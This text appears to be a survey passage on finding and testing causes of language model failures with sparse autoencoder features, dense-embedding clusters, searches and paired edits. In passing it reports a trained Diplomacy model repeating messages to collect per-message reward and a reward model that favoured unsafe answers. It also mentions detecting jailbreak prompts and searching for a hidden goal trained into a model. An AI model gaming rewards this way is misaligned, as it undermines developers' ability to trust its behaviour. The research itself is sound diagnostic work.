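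A current language model can read 600 failing prompts of 100 tokens each, or 60,000 tokens, at once. That removes the sampling problem of 2022, but the model may still count poorly. In the planted-correlation tests, the language model read 1,000 texts at a time and missed patterns that the feature counts recovered. A sensible approach is to have the language model propose hypotheses from the full list of failures, add hypotheses from the 20 or so features with the largest differences, and test both sets with the same judge on the same held-out prompts. The additional hypotheses take little extra work to test, and the held-out failure rates will show which source did better on this problem.

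## Grouping and finding failing inputs: features against dense embeddings

A set of 600 failures usually has more than one cause, and comparing all failing prompts with all passing ones mixes the causes together. An analyst may therefore want to sort the prompts into groups first, and later search a large archive for more examples of one kind of failure they have named. Dense embeddings are the usual tool for both tasks, and SAE features are an alternative.

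### Clusters of dense embeddings

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each failing prompt into a vector.
2. An algorithm such as UMAP compresses the vectors to a few dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together, because clusters are hard to detect among vectors with a thousand or more dimensions.
3. A clustering algorithm such as HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and leaves outliers unassigned.
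4. A language model reads some members of each cluster and writes a title for it.

*ProbeLLM* (2026), a system for diagnosing language model failures, refines the last step. It shows the language model that writes the title typical failures from the middle of the cluster and failures from its edge, and it pairs each edge failure with the most similar input that the tested model got right. Without these pairs, which show where the failures stop, the title may fit the passing inputs just as well.

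Clustering prompts by their dense embeddings tends to group them by topic, because much of a short text's meaning is its topic. Suppose 1,000 customer questions fall into ten topics of 100 each, and 12 questions in each topic make two requests at once. In each topic, the model fails on 10 of those 12 and on 5 of the other 88. Every topic has a failure rate of 15%, so comparing the clusters doesn't reveal that the model fails on 83% of the double requests and only 6% of the rest.

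One remedy is to put information about the failures into the vectors. *ProbeLLM* embeds the tested model's output and the checker's verdict along with the input. Saban combines the text embedding of each task with a record of which models fail on it, and gives the record most of the weight. This produced 25 clusters, most of which contain tasks from at least two benchmarks. Saban concludes that the record is more informative than the text for grouping failures. But the clusters overlap heavily, with a silhouette score of 0.119. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that a cluster's members are about as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own. Saban's method also requires running many models on the same prompts.

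Clustering descriptions of the failures doesn't necessarily remove the topics either. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which studies teams of language models, used GPT-4o-mini to describe what went wrong in 700 failed conversations, with a prompt that named no failure types. The researchers clustered the descriptions by their wording and settled on 16 clusters, the smallest number at which each cluster came mostly from one of the three kinds of task. Using more clusters subdivided the kinds of task without revealing new ways of failing. To keep the titles specific, the researchers banned words such as "verify", "share" and "communicate", which would fit almost any failed collaboration.

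### Clusters from a chosen set of features

An analyst who suspects that the form of a request matters more than its subject can use only the features that concern form. Jiang and colleagues start from a description of the aspect of interest, which a language model turns into a few key phrases. For each phrase, they keep the features (100, for example) whose names have the most similar dense embeddings, and they ignore all the others. They then record which of the kept features are present in each text and compare texts by Jaccard similarity, the number of features two texts share divided by the number found in at least one of them:

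$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here are three invented prompts on which a model fails, with the features that might be active on them.

| | Prompt | Features for the subject | Features for the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Move my flight to Friday and add a suitcase." | flights, luggage, days of the week | commands, two requests |
| 2 | "Can I take a suitcase on my Friday flight?" | flights, luggage, days of the week | yes-or-no questions |
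| 3 | "Reset my password and close my old account." | passwords, user accounts | commands, two requests |

| Pair | Similarity on all features | Similarity on form features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0/3 = 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 2/2 = 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0/8 = 0 | 0/3 = 0 |

The last step is spectral clustering. It treats the texts as a network in which the strength of each link is the similarity between two texts, and it divides the network where the links are weak. In practice, it finds the division from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities. With all the features, the two flight prompts have the strongest link, so they stay together and prompt 3 is separated. With only the form features, prompts 1 and 3 form a group. That grouping would help if the model did only one of the two things each prompt asked for.

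Jaccard similarity ignores features that both texts lack, which is essential with a large dictionary because any two texts share tens of thousands of absent features. But it gives every present feature the same weight. A feature active on nearly every text makes all pairs look more alike. If the SAE has split dates into eight features, dates can count up to eight times.

To title a cluster, Jiang and colleagues find the five features most over-represented in it relative to the texts outside it, and the five texts most strongly linked to the rest of the cluster. They give a language model this material for all the clusters at once and instruct it to make every title different.

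### Tests of the two kinds of cluster

Jiang and colleagues first used 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied independently along four axes:

- topic (health, technology, sports or politics)
- sentiment (positive or negative)
- time frame (past, present or future)
- style (factual or narrative).

Features separated the paragraphs along each axis more precisely than either an ordinary dense embedding or an "instruction-tuned" embedding, which takes an instruction about what to pay attention to. Both embeddings mostly grouped the paragraphs by topic, even when the target was something else. The test was easy for features because every paragraph had a clear value on each axis, and the values correspond to concepts that a large feature dictionary is likely to contain.

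The second test used 1,000 worked solutions from the mathematics dataset GSM8K and kept the 500 features whose names were closest to "step by step reasoning". Because there were no correct groups to compare with, a language model assigned each solution to a cluster using only the cluster descriptions. A cluster's accuracy is the share of its members that the language model assigned back to it. With three clusters, guessing would score about 0.33. Jiang and colleagues also measured how close together each cluster's members are in the dense embedding space, as a z-score relative to a random sample of texts. A more negative score means a tighter cluster.

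| Method | What the cluster's solutions share | Accuracy | Tightness (z-score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense embedding | time, distance and speed | 0.42 | −16.0 |
| Dense embedding | costs, purchases and change | 0.94 | −45.9 |
| Dense embedding | counting objects | 0.98 | −22.4 |
| Features | steps marked "First" and "Then" | 0.75 | −2.4 |
| Features | reasoning linked by "so" and "since" | 0.55 | −4.2 |
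| Features | a direct style of solution | 0.73 | −4.3 |

The instruction-tuned embedding also grouped the solutions by subject (time, money and counting), although its instruction was to consider the reasoning style.

The features grouped the inputs differently from the dense embedding, but not more cleanly. The feature clusters have an average accuracy of 0.68, against 0.78 for the dense clusters, and the worst of the six clusters is a dense one. The feature clusters have z-scores close to zero, so they look almost like random samples in the dense space, and someone clustering dense embeddings would be unlikely to find them.

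Results were similar for descriptions of films. The instruction-tuned embedding still grouped them largely by genre when instructed to consider how the characters are described, and its five clusters had accuracies between 0.34 and 0.87. The features produced groups such as unlikely pairs of characters, with accuracies between 0.17 and 0.71, the lowest of which is worse than guessing among five clusters. Without any filter, the features grouped the descriptions by how they begin, for example with "A" or "An", with the main character's name or with "The story of". Few analysts would want to group films this way, but the grouping could be the right one for studying a model that fails on certain phrasings. On larger and more varied collections of chat prompts, chat answers and web text, the two methods were about equally accurate, though the feature clusters varied more in accuracy.

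Jiang and colleagues caution that an SAE, unlike an embedding model, does not learn to place similar texts close together. If a dictionary has many features for sadness and few for surprise, clustering may separate kinds of sadness from one another before it separates sadness from surprise. When they tried to recover the sentiment and emotion labels of tweets, neither the embeddings nor the features matched the labels well, and they found no combination of key phrases and number of features that worked.

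None of these tests involved failures. To study failures with either kind of cluster, an analyst should cluster passing and failing prompts together and compare failure rates between clusters. If the analyst clusters only the failures and finds that 30% concern money, the reason may be that 30% of all prompts do. The analyst also has to guess which aspect of the prompts might matter, though not which specific property. Trying several aspects takes little computation, because the stored feature vectors don't change.

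### Searching for more cases of a named failure

An analyst who knows that a chatbot sometimes gets stuck repeating itself may want to find every case in an archive. Ordinary search engines look for texts about a subject, but this search is for texts with a particular property, even if the property is never mentioned in them. Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark for this kind of search from six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 properties per collection, and used a language model to judge which texts have each property.

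The feature-based search finds features whose names resemble the query, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones and ranks the rest. Each text's score is a weighted sum of its activations on the remaining features. In the strongest competing method, which uses dense embeddings, a language model writes example phrases that a matching text might contain, and the search finds texts whose embeddings are close to those of the phrases.

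The table gives the mean average precision over all queries for each collection. Each relevant text in a ranked list gets a score, the share of texts up to and including it that are relevant, and average precision is the mean of these scores. If only two texts are relevant and they rank first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

| Collection | Dense embeddings | Features | Both rankings merged |
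|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Chat answers | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Web text, books and code (the Pile) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Short stories | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Features did clearly better than dense embeddings on three collections and about equally well on two. They did worse on chat prompts, the collection closest to the failing inputs an analyst would search. Merging the two rankings beat both methods on every collection except the reasoning traces, so the methods evidently find different texts.

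On the query about repetitive answers, the features reached an average precision of 0.53 and the dense embeddings 0.13. A plain embedding search returned texts about the subject, such as one on a model's corrupted context memory. The features returned answers that repeat themselves, including one that keeps repeating a French phrase about fear and another that lists diced tomato and onion again and again. The dictionary has several features whose labels describe a model stuck in a loop, and the reader model apparently detects repetition as it processes the text.

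Among chat prompts, features were far better than dense embeddings at finding those that mix languages (0.81 against 0.24) or contain emojis (0.48 against 0.07). They were far worse at finding requests for a story (0.11 against 0.72) or a joke (0.44 against 0.86). These are the extreme cases from 30 to 50 queries. The pattern makes sense because a language model can easily write phrases that resemble a request for a story, while a prompt that switches languages could be about anything.

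A feature's name can also mislead the search. For the story requests, the top feature's name covered any request for creative writing. A temperature setting controls how the weights are spread over the selected features. At the lowest temperature, which relies mostly on the top feature, results were poor on every collection. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to names that are both too narrow and too imprecise, so a search for one property usually needs several features.

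### Features as classifiers

An analyst who has labelled examples of the property can train a classifier on them instead of searching. The evidence against using SAE features for this is strong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), discussed earlier, compared SAE-based classifiers with ordinary ones on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The ordinary classifiers, of five kinds, were trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. The SAE version was an L1-regularised regression on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

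They then tested whether SAEs would improve results for someone who already has the ordinary methods. For each task, this person tries every method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on the test data. When SAEs were among the options, an SAE classifier did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than without SAEs.

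SAEs did not help on average in any of four harder conditions, even though a few readable features should be less prone to fitting noise. The researchers reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested on texts unlike the training texts. Failure labels also tend to be scarce, unbalanced and noisy, so the results suggest that an analyst who only wants to predict which prompts will fail should use the raw activations.

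Features can be fragile. In one test, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. After the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not activate on the French phrase.

How often SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones depends on which tokens each can use. SAE classifiers that used only the last token won on 2.2% of tasks. When the researchers took each feature's maximum over all tokens, as a failure search typically does, the share rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 tasks. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers could also use all the tokens, through a learned weighting, so the 19.6% figure alone would have made SAEs look much more useful than they were.

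In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind report similar results on a single, more practical task, detecting harmful requests. Some of these requests were disguised by "jailbreaks", which are wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards. The team trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on others with new jailbreaks. A linear probe, a simple classifier on the raw activations, was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier with about five or more SAE features was nearly perfect on prompts like the training ones but, contrary to the team's expectations, did worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

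They did report one success. In an early version of their data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because some harmless requests were questions while every harmful request was an instruction. They removed this and other accidental differences, which also helped the linear probe they were comparing against. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

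### Known and unknown properties

These results fit the distinction that Peng and colleagues draw between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. In the 2026 version of their argument, an unknown concept need not be unfamiliar. A researcher understands surprise but may not know beforehand that it predicts clicks on a headline. Similarly, an analyst may know what a double request is but not that double requests cause the failures. Peng and colleagues add that unreliable features do less harm in a search than in a classifier, because the researcher can test a named concept without using the feature again, as HypotheSAEs does.

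Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, objected to the conclusions drawn from the Google DeepMind results. In his view, even a perfect SAE might not give better classifiers than a linear probe, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. If he is right, the negative results are weaker evidence about the quality of SAEs than they seem. Neel Nanda, who worked on both that project and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, replied that this experiment was only one reason he had changed his mind. He said that several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had shown many defects, and the few successes seemed contrived or were cases of discovery.

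Marks also questioned how well SAEs do at discovery, since simpler methods had caught up there too. In one exercise, teams looked for a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model, and searching the training data by meaning worked well. Another participant in the discussion compared SAEs to clustering, as an unsupervised technique, and thought it unclear whether they generate better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to a model's internals. Marks agreed with the comparison and said he had always treated SAEs as a tool for "fancy clustering".

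He disagreed, however, about where the value of interpretability lies. He put only about 35% of the expected value in finding unexpected problems, and thought more of it comes from cases where the problem is known but nobody has data that isolates it. In one experiment, he and his colleagues made a classifier of people's occupations ignore gender by switching off features related to it, without any examples labelled by gender. The method acts on a known concept, and few other methods can attempt this without such labels. Marks conceded that it later turned out that simply deleting gendered words worked well on the same task.

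The search benchmark also complicates the distinction. The searcher names the property beforehand there too, yet features did as well as dense embeddings or better on most collections. Unlike in the classification tasks, the searcher had a description but no labelled examples. Whether labelled examples exist seems to explain these results better than whether the concept is known. A linear probe is hard to beat when there are a few hundred examples, but features are competitive when there is only a description. Peng and colleagues allow for something like this, since they no longer rule out that SAEs will prove useful for known concepts and cite several recent positive results.

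HypotheSAEs directly supports the claim about discovery, finding about twice as many significant hypotheses as BERTopic's clusters of dense embeddings. The evidence that features beat other methods is weaker. Language models did about as well as features at comparing two models' answers. A feature had also helped Kantamneni and colleagues find a flaw in a collection of human and AI-written texts, where AI texts tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. They later ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. This test somewhat favored the classifier, because they already knew what to look for.

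A linear probe trained on failure labels gives a single direction, so if double requests, American dates and country names all cause failures, the probe mixes them. SAE features can separate these causes and give each its own failure rate. Features can also expose wrong labels. In a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a feature for ungrammatical text conflicted with many of the labels. A majority vote of three language models classed 25% of a sample of 1,000 as mislabelled. On those sentences, the feature was right more often than a classifier trained on the raw activations, though the classifier also flagged many of the bad labels.

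A more direct test of discovery would start from known failure patterns. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) shows that, for various pairs of model and dataset, some groups of questions defined by the dataset's own labels are large and error-prone enough to be worth knowing about. It then tests whether clustering embeddings or prompting a language model can recover these groups from the model's mistakes. Testing SAE features on the same groups would show whether they find real causes of failure that the other two methods miss.

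## Testing whether a hypothesis is true and useful

Feature A led to the hypothesis that a model fails more often on prompts where dates have the month before the day. An analyst can test this hypothesis in four ways, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest and from least to most work.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A judge model marks which held-out prompts have the property | prompts with the property also fail more often in new data | something that accompanies the property may cause the failures |
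| Someone predicts which prompts fail, with and without the hypothesis | the words help to recognise failures | the same, and the examples may be untypical |
| The analyst writes prompts with and without the property and runs the model on them | the edit changes the failure rate | the edit may have changed something else as well |
| The analyst changes the model's instructions or training data | acting on the hypothesis changes the model | the change may work for some other reason |

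HypotheSAEs relies on the judge's marks, which remove most chance findings at little cost. But a hypothesis that only restates the failure, such as "asks a difficult question", can easily pass.

### Do the words help anyone predict?

Yan and colleagues tried the prediction test on transcripts of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate by message and compete for territory. They trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn a high score more likely. Their outcome was the stage of training rather than failure, so they asked what the model did more or less often as training went on.

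Most of the analysis covers 900 games of about 50,000 tokens each from a successful training run. The researchers ran the games through a separate model, Gemma 3 27B, and encoded its activations with an SAE that has 262,000 features. They pooled each feature over the trained model's own messages in four ways and correlated each result with the training step in two ways. Summing the feature and using a rank correlation gave the highest share of useful features, but they kept all eight combinations because each found different kinds of feature.

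Few single features were informative about the model's behaviour, even when they were named correctly. A language model therefore rated how interesting each feature was, removed the uninteresting ones and grouped the rest into "meta-features". One meta-feature combines four features about Napoleon, empire and royal titles, which became more active as the model began to play an emperor.

Grouping may also help because many single features are hard to interpret. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 random features from what appears to be the same SAE. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most had no clear pattern in common. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate published name. Yan and colleagues named the features themselves, which avoids the inaccurate published names but not the features that lack a clear pattern.

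For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the games, first one by one and then in batches, and Claude Opus 4.5 generated hypotheses from the batch summaries. Three developers of the training environment rated hypotheses from all three sources without knowing the source of each.

| Source of the hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated clear enough to apply | Helped judge models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
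| Meta-features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |
| Summaries by a language model | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |

For the last column, three judge models received two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five batches of training and one from the last five. They predicted which came later, once without the hypothesis and once with it. A hypothesis counted as helpful if it raised their accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The developers liked the summary hypotheses best, but few of these helped the judges.

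This test is easy for features because one excerpt in each pair came from passages that illustrated the hypothesis, while the other was random. Suppose the hypothesis is that royal titles become more common. A judge shown a late passage full of royal titles and a random early one picks correctly even if the titles were equally common throughout. The result therefore mainly shows that the hypothesis's wording describes the feature's passages. When both excerpts were drawn at random, the average gain was 7.0 percentage points for features and 8.3 for summaries, so the features had no advantage.

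The counts of 26, 9 and 3 also seem to depend on how much data each source got. A gain of 34.0 points was significant for one meta-feature (p below 0.0001), while a gain of 35.0 points for a single feature was not (p = 0.071). With the stated 50 pairs, a 35-point gain would be significant for any possible pattern of answers. The single features and the summaries therefore probably had fewer usable pairs or a stricter correction. Pooling three judges' answers on the same pair also exaggerates the evidence, because the answers are not independent.

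### The same test with people

Yan and colleagues then gave the task to 32 volunteers, using 12 hypotheses from meta-features and 6 from summaries. Each person judged five pairs without a hypothesis and the same five with one. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Here are some of the results with a hypothesis.

| Hypothesis about the model as training goes on | Source | Accuracy |
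|---|---|---|
| claims territory in possessive language | meta-feature | 100% |
| concentrates on attacking Germany | summaries | 89% |
| plays an emperor | meta-feature | 83% |
| proposes formal non-aggression pacts | meta-feature | 33% |
| takes more risks | summaries | 22% |
| negotiates in foreign languages | meta-feature | 20% |
| struggles less with the tool for submitting orders | summaries | 0% |

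Seven of the twelve meta-features and one of the six summary hypotheses raised the volunteers' accuracy. The others lowered it. The foreign-language hypothesis had raised the judge models' accuracy by 34 points, but it lowered the volunteers' by 28. Yan and colleagues point out that several of its excerpts contained no foreign language. That would explain an accuracy near 50%, but not the volunteers' accuracy of 20%.

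Much of the rest may be noise. The volunteers gave 277 answers, including about eight per hypothesis with the hypothesis shown. Someone guessing on eight pairs gets at most two right about 14% of the time, so two or three of the 18 hypotheses should score that low by luck, but six did. The results vary more than chance would predict, but no single row in the table is reliable.

The wording of the question may have contributed. Three of the 18 hypotheses describe something that becomes rarer, such as tool errors, and their accuracies were 0%, 20% and 25%. To apply these hypotheses correctly, a volunteer has to pick the excerpt *without* the property as the later one. Some volunteers may have reversed this, so the hypotheses could be true despite the low accuracies.

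The test is easy to adapt to failing inputs. A colleague sees pairs of prompts, one that the model failed and one that it passed, and guesses which is which before and after reading the hypothesis. The pairs should be random, or at least chosen without regard to the feature. A hypothesis that doesn't improve the guesses may still be true. If it covers only a few prompts, the colleague will need to see many pairs before it can make a difference.

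### One feature that separated two training runs

Yan and colleagues also had a second training run whose score stopped improving. The two runs earned about the same reward up to the ninth batch. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 20 features to tell which run a game came from. The classifier's AUC was at least 0.8 from the sixth batch on and nearly perfect after the ninth.

A single feature, which responded to correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game, accounted for most of this. The model learned to use the tool in the successful run but not in the other. The feature's activation began to diverge between the runs three batches before the reward did, so it could have served as an early warning.

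That diagnosis is useful, and anyone can check it by counting the tool calls. It is weaker evidence that the method can predict failures, because any two runs differ in some ways and the researchers knew which one had failed when they looked. No one has tested whether the feature would have flagged a third run in advance.

The features also revealed faults in the successful run. The model received a small reward for each message and learned to send the same message repeatedly. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A plain text search confirmed both behaviors.

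### A paired test for one hypothesis

None of these tests shows that the property causes the failures. For that, the analyst has to change the property and leave everything else as it is. For the date hypothesis, a minimal version has four steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from those that contain a date such as "March 4", including prompts the model gets right.
2. Write two new versions of each. One changes the date to "4 March". The other keeps the date and rewords a similar number of tokens somewhere else.
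3. Run the model on both versions and label the answers in the same way, without showing the labeller which version is which.
4. Count the pairs in which only one version fails.

Step 2 includes a rewording because models react to almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference was not significant, so the first rate alone could be mistaken for gender bias.

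Skipping this control is especially risky when the test uses only known failures. Suppose a model fails on 15% of prompts, and a harmless rewording changes the outcome on 14% of prompts, half in each direction. The rewording then repairs 7 of every 15 failures, or 47%. If an analyst removes the American dates from failing prompts and 47% of the failures disappear, the result is no evidence that the dates caused them.

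A control edit should also change about as much text as the edit being tested. On two of three medical questions, Yang and colleagues found that a small Llama model changed its answer for 5–6% of patients when they reworded 5% of the tokens, and for 13–14% when they reworded 60%. They then repeated an earlier analysis that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice, this time using rewordings of matched size as the control. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none concerned gender.

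Running the unedited prompt several times can't replace a comparison with rewordings, because it measures how much the model's answers vary by chance but not how much they vary with wording. In the same data, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the chance variation, but 12 of those 14 disappeared in the comparison with rewordings.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different outcomes, because the others carry no information about the effect. If the date makes no difference, the American version should be the one that fails in about half of these pairs. For example, if only the American version fails in 17 of 60 pairs and only the other version fails in 4, the p-value is about 0.007.

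The number of pairs the analyst needs depends on two quantities. Let $\delta$ be the true difference in failure rate between the two versions, and $\psi$ the share of pairs in which exactly one version fails. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the analyst needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. The share $\psi$ includes failures that go against the hypothesis, where only the "4 March" version fails. The table gives the result for two levels of these.

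| True difference in failure rate | 3% of pairs go the other way | 7% of pairs go the other way |
|---|---|---|
| 21 points | 46 pairs | 60 pairs |
| 10 points | 124 pairs | 186 pairs |
| 5 points | 343 pairs | 595 pairs |

Feature A's gap was 21 points, but chance and confounding may have inflated it, so it is safer to plan for a gap of 10 points and about 190 pairs. An analyst who tests ten hypotheses should use a significance threshold of 0.005, which requires about 70% more pairs per hypothesis.

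Every pair should come from a different prompt. It also helps to run the test in reverse, by adding American dates to prompts that have European ones. If the result holds in both directions, it is less likely to be an accident of the editing.

With multiple-choice answers, the analyst can compare the probability the model assigns to the right answer, if the provider reveals it. This detects much smaller effects than counting failures does, though they may be too small to matter. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies, Qwen3-32B's preference for "professor" over "nurse" shifted measurably, but its answer changed in only 0.7% more cases than with a rewording. A team that cares about wrong answers can ignore an effect of that size, but it may matter in a bias audit.

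A null result also needs careful interpretation. Yang and colleagues note that some paraphrases change the meaning slightly, so the real edit must have a larger effect to stand out from them. An analyst should therefore read a sample of the paraphrases before concluding that the property is harmless.

When a hypothesis concerns inputs, the natural test is to change the input. Switching the feature off inside the model instead tests how the model responds to an internal edit. Guo and colleagues prove that the activations and outputs recorded on ordinary prompts do not generally determine the effect of such an edit. Those recordings show the model's response only along directions in which the activations vary, so two models could match on every recorded prompt and still respond differently to the same edit. In their experiments, almost all of a typical edit lay outside the range that the recorded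 prompts covered, though each group had at most eleven prompts.

### Which prompts trigger "I hope it is correct"

In their study of Tulu 3, Jiang and colleagues took a hypothesis from a co-occurrence search and tested it on new prompts. The search had linked mathematics prompts in the training data to the sentence "I hope it is correct" in the responses. A language model given the same data did not find this link.

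Jiang and colleagues found in the documentation that the sentence came from the data's creators, who had told the model that wrote the answers to use this format. It was unclear whether the creators wanted Tulu 3 to learn the format, or which properties of a prompt would make Tulu 3 use it. Mathematics was the obvious candidate, but the mathematics prompts whose answers contained the sentence also tended to have several parts and a character in a story, so the training data alone couldn't show which of these properties would trigger it.

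The researchers therefore had a language model write new problems that varied in subject, difficulty, typesetting, number of parts and whether they included a character. The instructions separated properties that usually occur together. A problem could have two or three numbered parts, a single part, or a single part that presented its information as a list, which makes it possible to tell whether the trigger is the list or the several questions. The character could be named, unnamed or absent.

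Tulu 3 had learned the sentence, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from the same family, never produced it. Several parts and a character were enough to trigger it in some programming problems, where it has no purpose. Problems with one part and no character triggered it less. Tulu 3 had thus learned to associate the sentence with the form of a problem as well as its subject.

This is a strong design because the new problems break up the combinations that the training data contained. The test isn't strictly paired, since the problems aren't edited copies of one another, so differences between groups could partly reflect other aspects of the problems. With enough problems in each group, most of these should average out. The missing step is to delete the sentence from the training data, retrain the model and check that the habit disappears.

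*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes how developers assemble training data from separate collections, each with its own purpose, and how models learn accidental correlations within them. The result can be harmless, such as a stray closing sentence, but it can also be a real error. If the prompts in a programming collection are unusually formal, a model may take formal language as a request for code. In the paper's example of such a failure, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13 and replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

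### Putting the hypotheses into a prompt

A hypothesis about failures suggests a repair. If American dates cause errors, explaining the date format in the system prompt should reduce them, and running the model with and without the explanation will show whether it does.

Yan and colleagues ran a similar test for success instead of failure. In the system prompt of an untrained Qwen3 model that played France, they described ten behaviours that had become more common during training, such as issuing ultimatums and building coalitions. They included three example messages for each behaviour. The model's average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65.

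The statistics behind this gain don't fit the stated design. The paper describes ten games with the added text and ten without, and reports scores of 43.65 ± 8.06 and 38.20 ± 2.24, with t = 2.91 and p = 0.006. If the ± values are standard deviations, ten games in each group give

$$t = \frac{43.65-38.20}{\sqrt{8.06^2/10 + 2.24^2/10}} \approx 2.06$$

and a p-value between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on the version of the test. Twenty games in each group would give 2.91, and the reported p-value fits twenty as well. If the ± values were standard errors instead, t would be only 0.65. Either the researchers ran forty games and misdescribed them, or the gain falls just short of the usual threshold.

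The gain is also hard to interpret. The paper attributes all ten behaviours to meta-features, but two of them, a focus on Germany and calculated risk-taking, closely match hypotheses from the language model's summaries. The added text also contained thirty sample messages, and the control prompt had none, so the improvement may come from seeing how a trained player writes rather than from the ten descriptions. A better control would include thirty messages drawn at random from the same transcripts. Testing the behaviours one at a time would show which of them matter, but would take many more games.

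### Changing the training data

The most demanding of the four tests is to change the data that causes the failure according to the hypothesis, retrain the model and see whether the failure goes away. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) did this with preference data. Developers train chatbots on this data, which consists of people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Annotators may reward things that the developers never intended.

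The method resembles HypotheSAEs but works on pairs of answers. The researchers subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train a small SAE on the differences, with 32 features and about four active for each pair. GPT-5 names the features. For each name, a smaller model marks which answer in each of 300 held-out pairs shows more of the named property, and the researchers drop names whose marks don't correlate with the feature. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length.

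The features captured real reasons for people's choices. Some annotators in one dataset had explained their choices in writing. A judge model matched 60% of these explanations to at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random.

Preferences differed across the seven datasets. In Chatbot Arena, a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, answering a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. A preference confirmed on held-out pairs from one dataset may therefore reverse in another.

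A true correlation can also be misinterpreted. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that stressed sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of those prompts. A model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid the subject where it is relevant.

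To test the finding about refusals, the researchers took up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs on which the refusal feature was most active and swapped the winner and the loser. In these pairs, one answer typically refused a harmful request and the other complied. They then trained a reward model, which learns to predict people's choices and scores answers during a chatbot's training. On the safety questions of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, its accuracy was 8.9% with the original labels and 46.2% with 1,000 labels swapped. Guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on the other questions, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

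In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (ICLR 2026, oral presentation), the original reward model did far worse than guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Changing a small part of the data removed much of that preference. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers acted on the feature and the failure became rarer.

Even so, the experiment supports the hypothesis more than it supports the SAE. It compared against unchanged labels, so it doesn't show whether a judge model searching for refusals would have picked out the right pairs just as well. The judge would probably have found many of them, but only after someone had thought to look for refusals. The trained model was also a reward model, and a chatbot trained on its scores might not improve as much in safety.

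Swapping labels also overrules the people who gave them. Few developers would object in this case, but some users vote against refusals because the refusals are unnecessary. If a feature doesn't separate these from proper refusals, swapping labels based on it would make a chatbot refuse too much. The researchers confirmed that pairs with large values of the feature contained proper refusals of toxic requests. Anyone who relabels data by feature should also read pairs near the cutoff, where the feature is weaker and mistakes are more likely.
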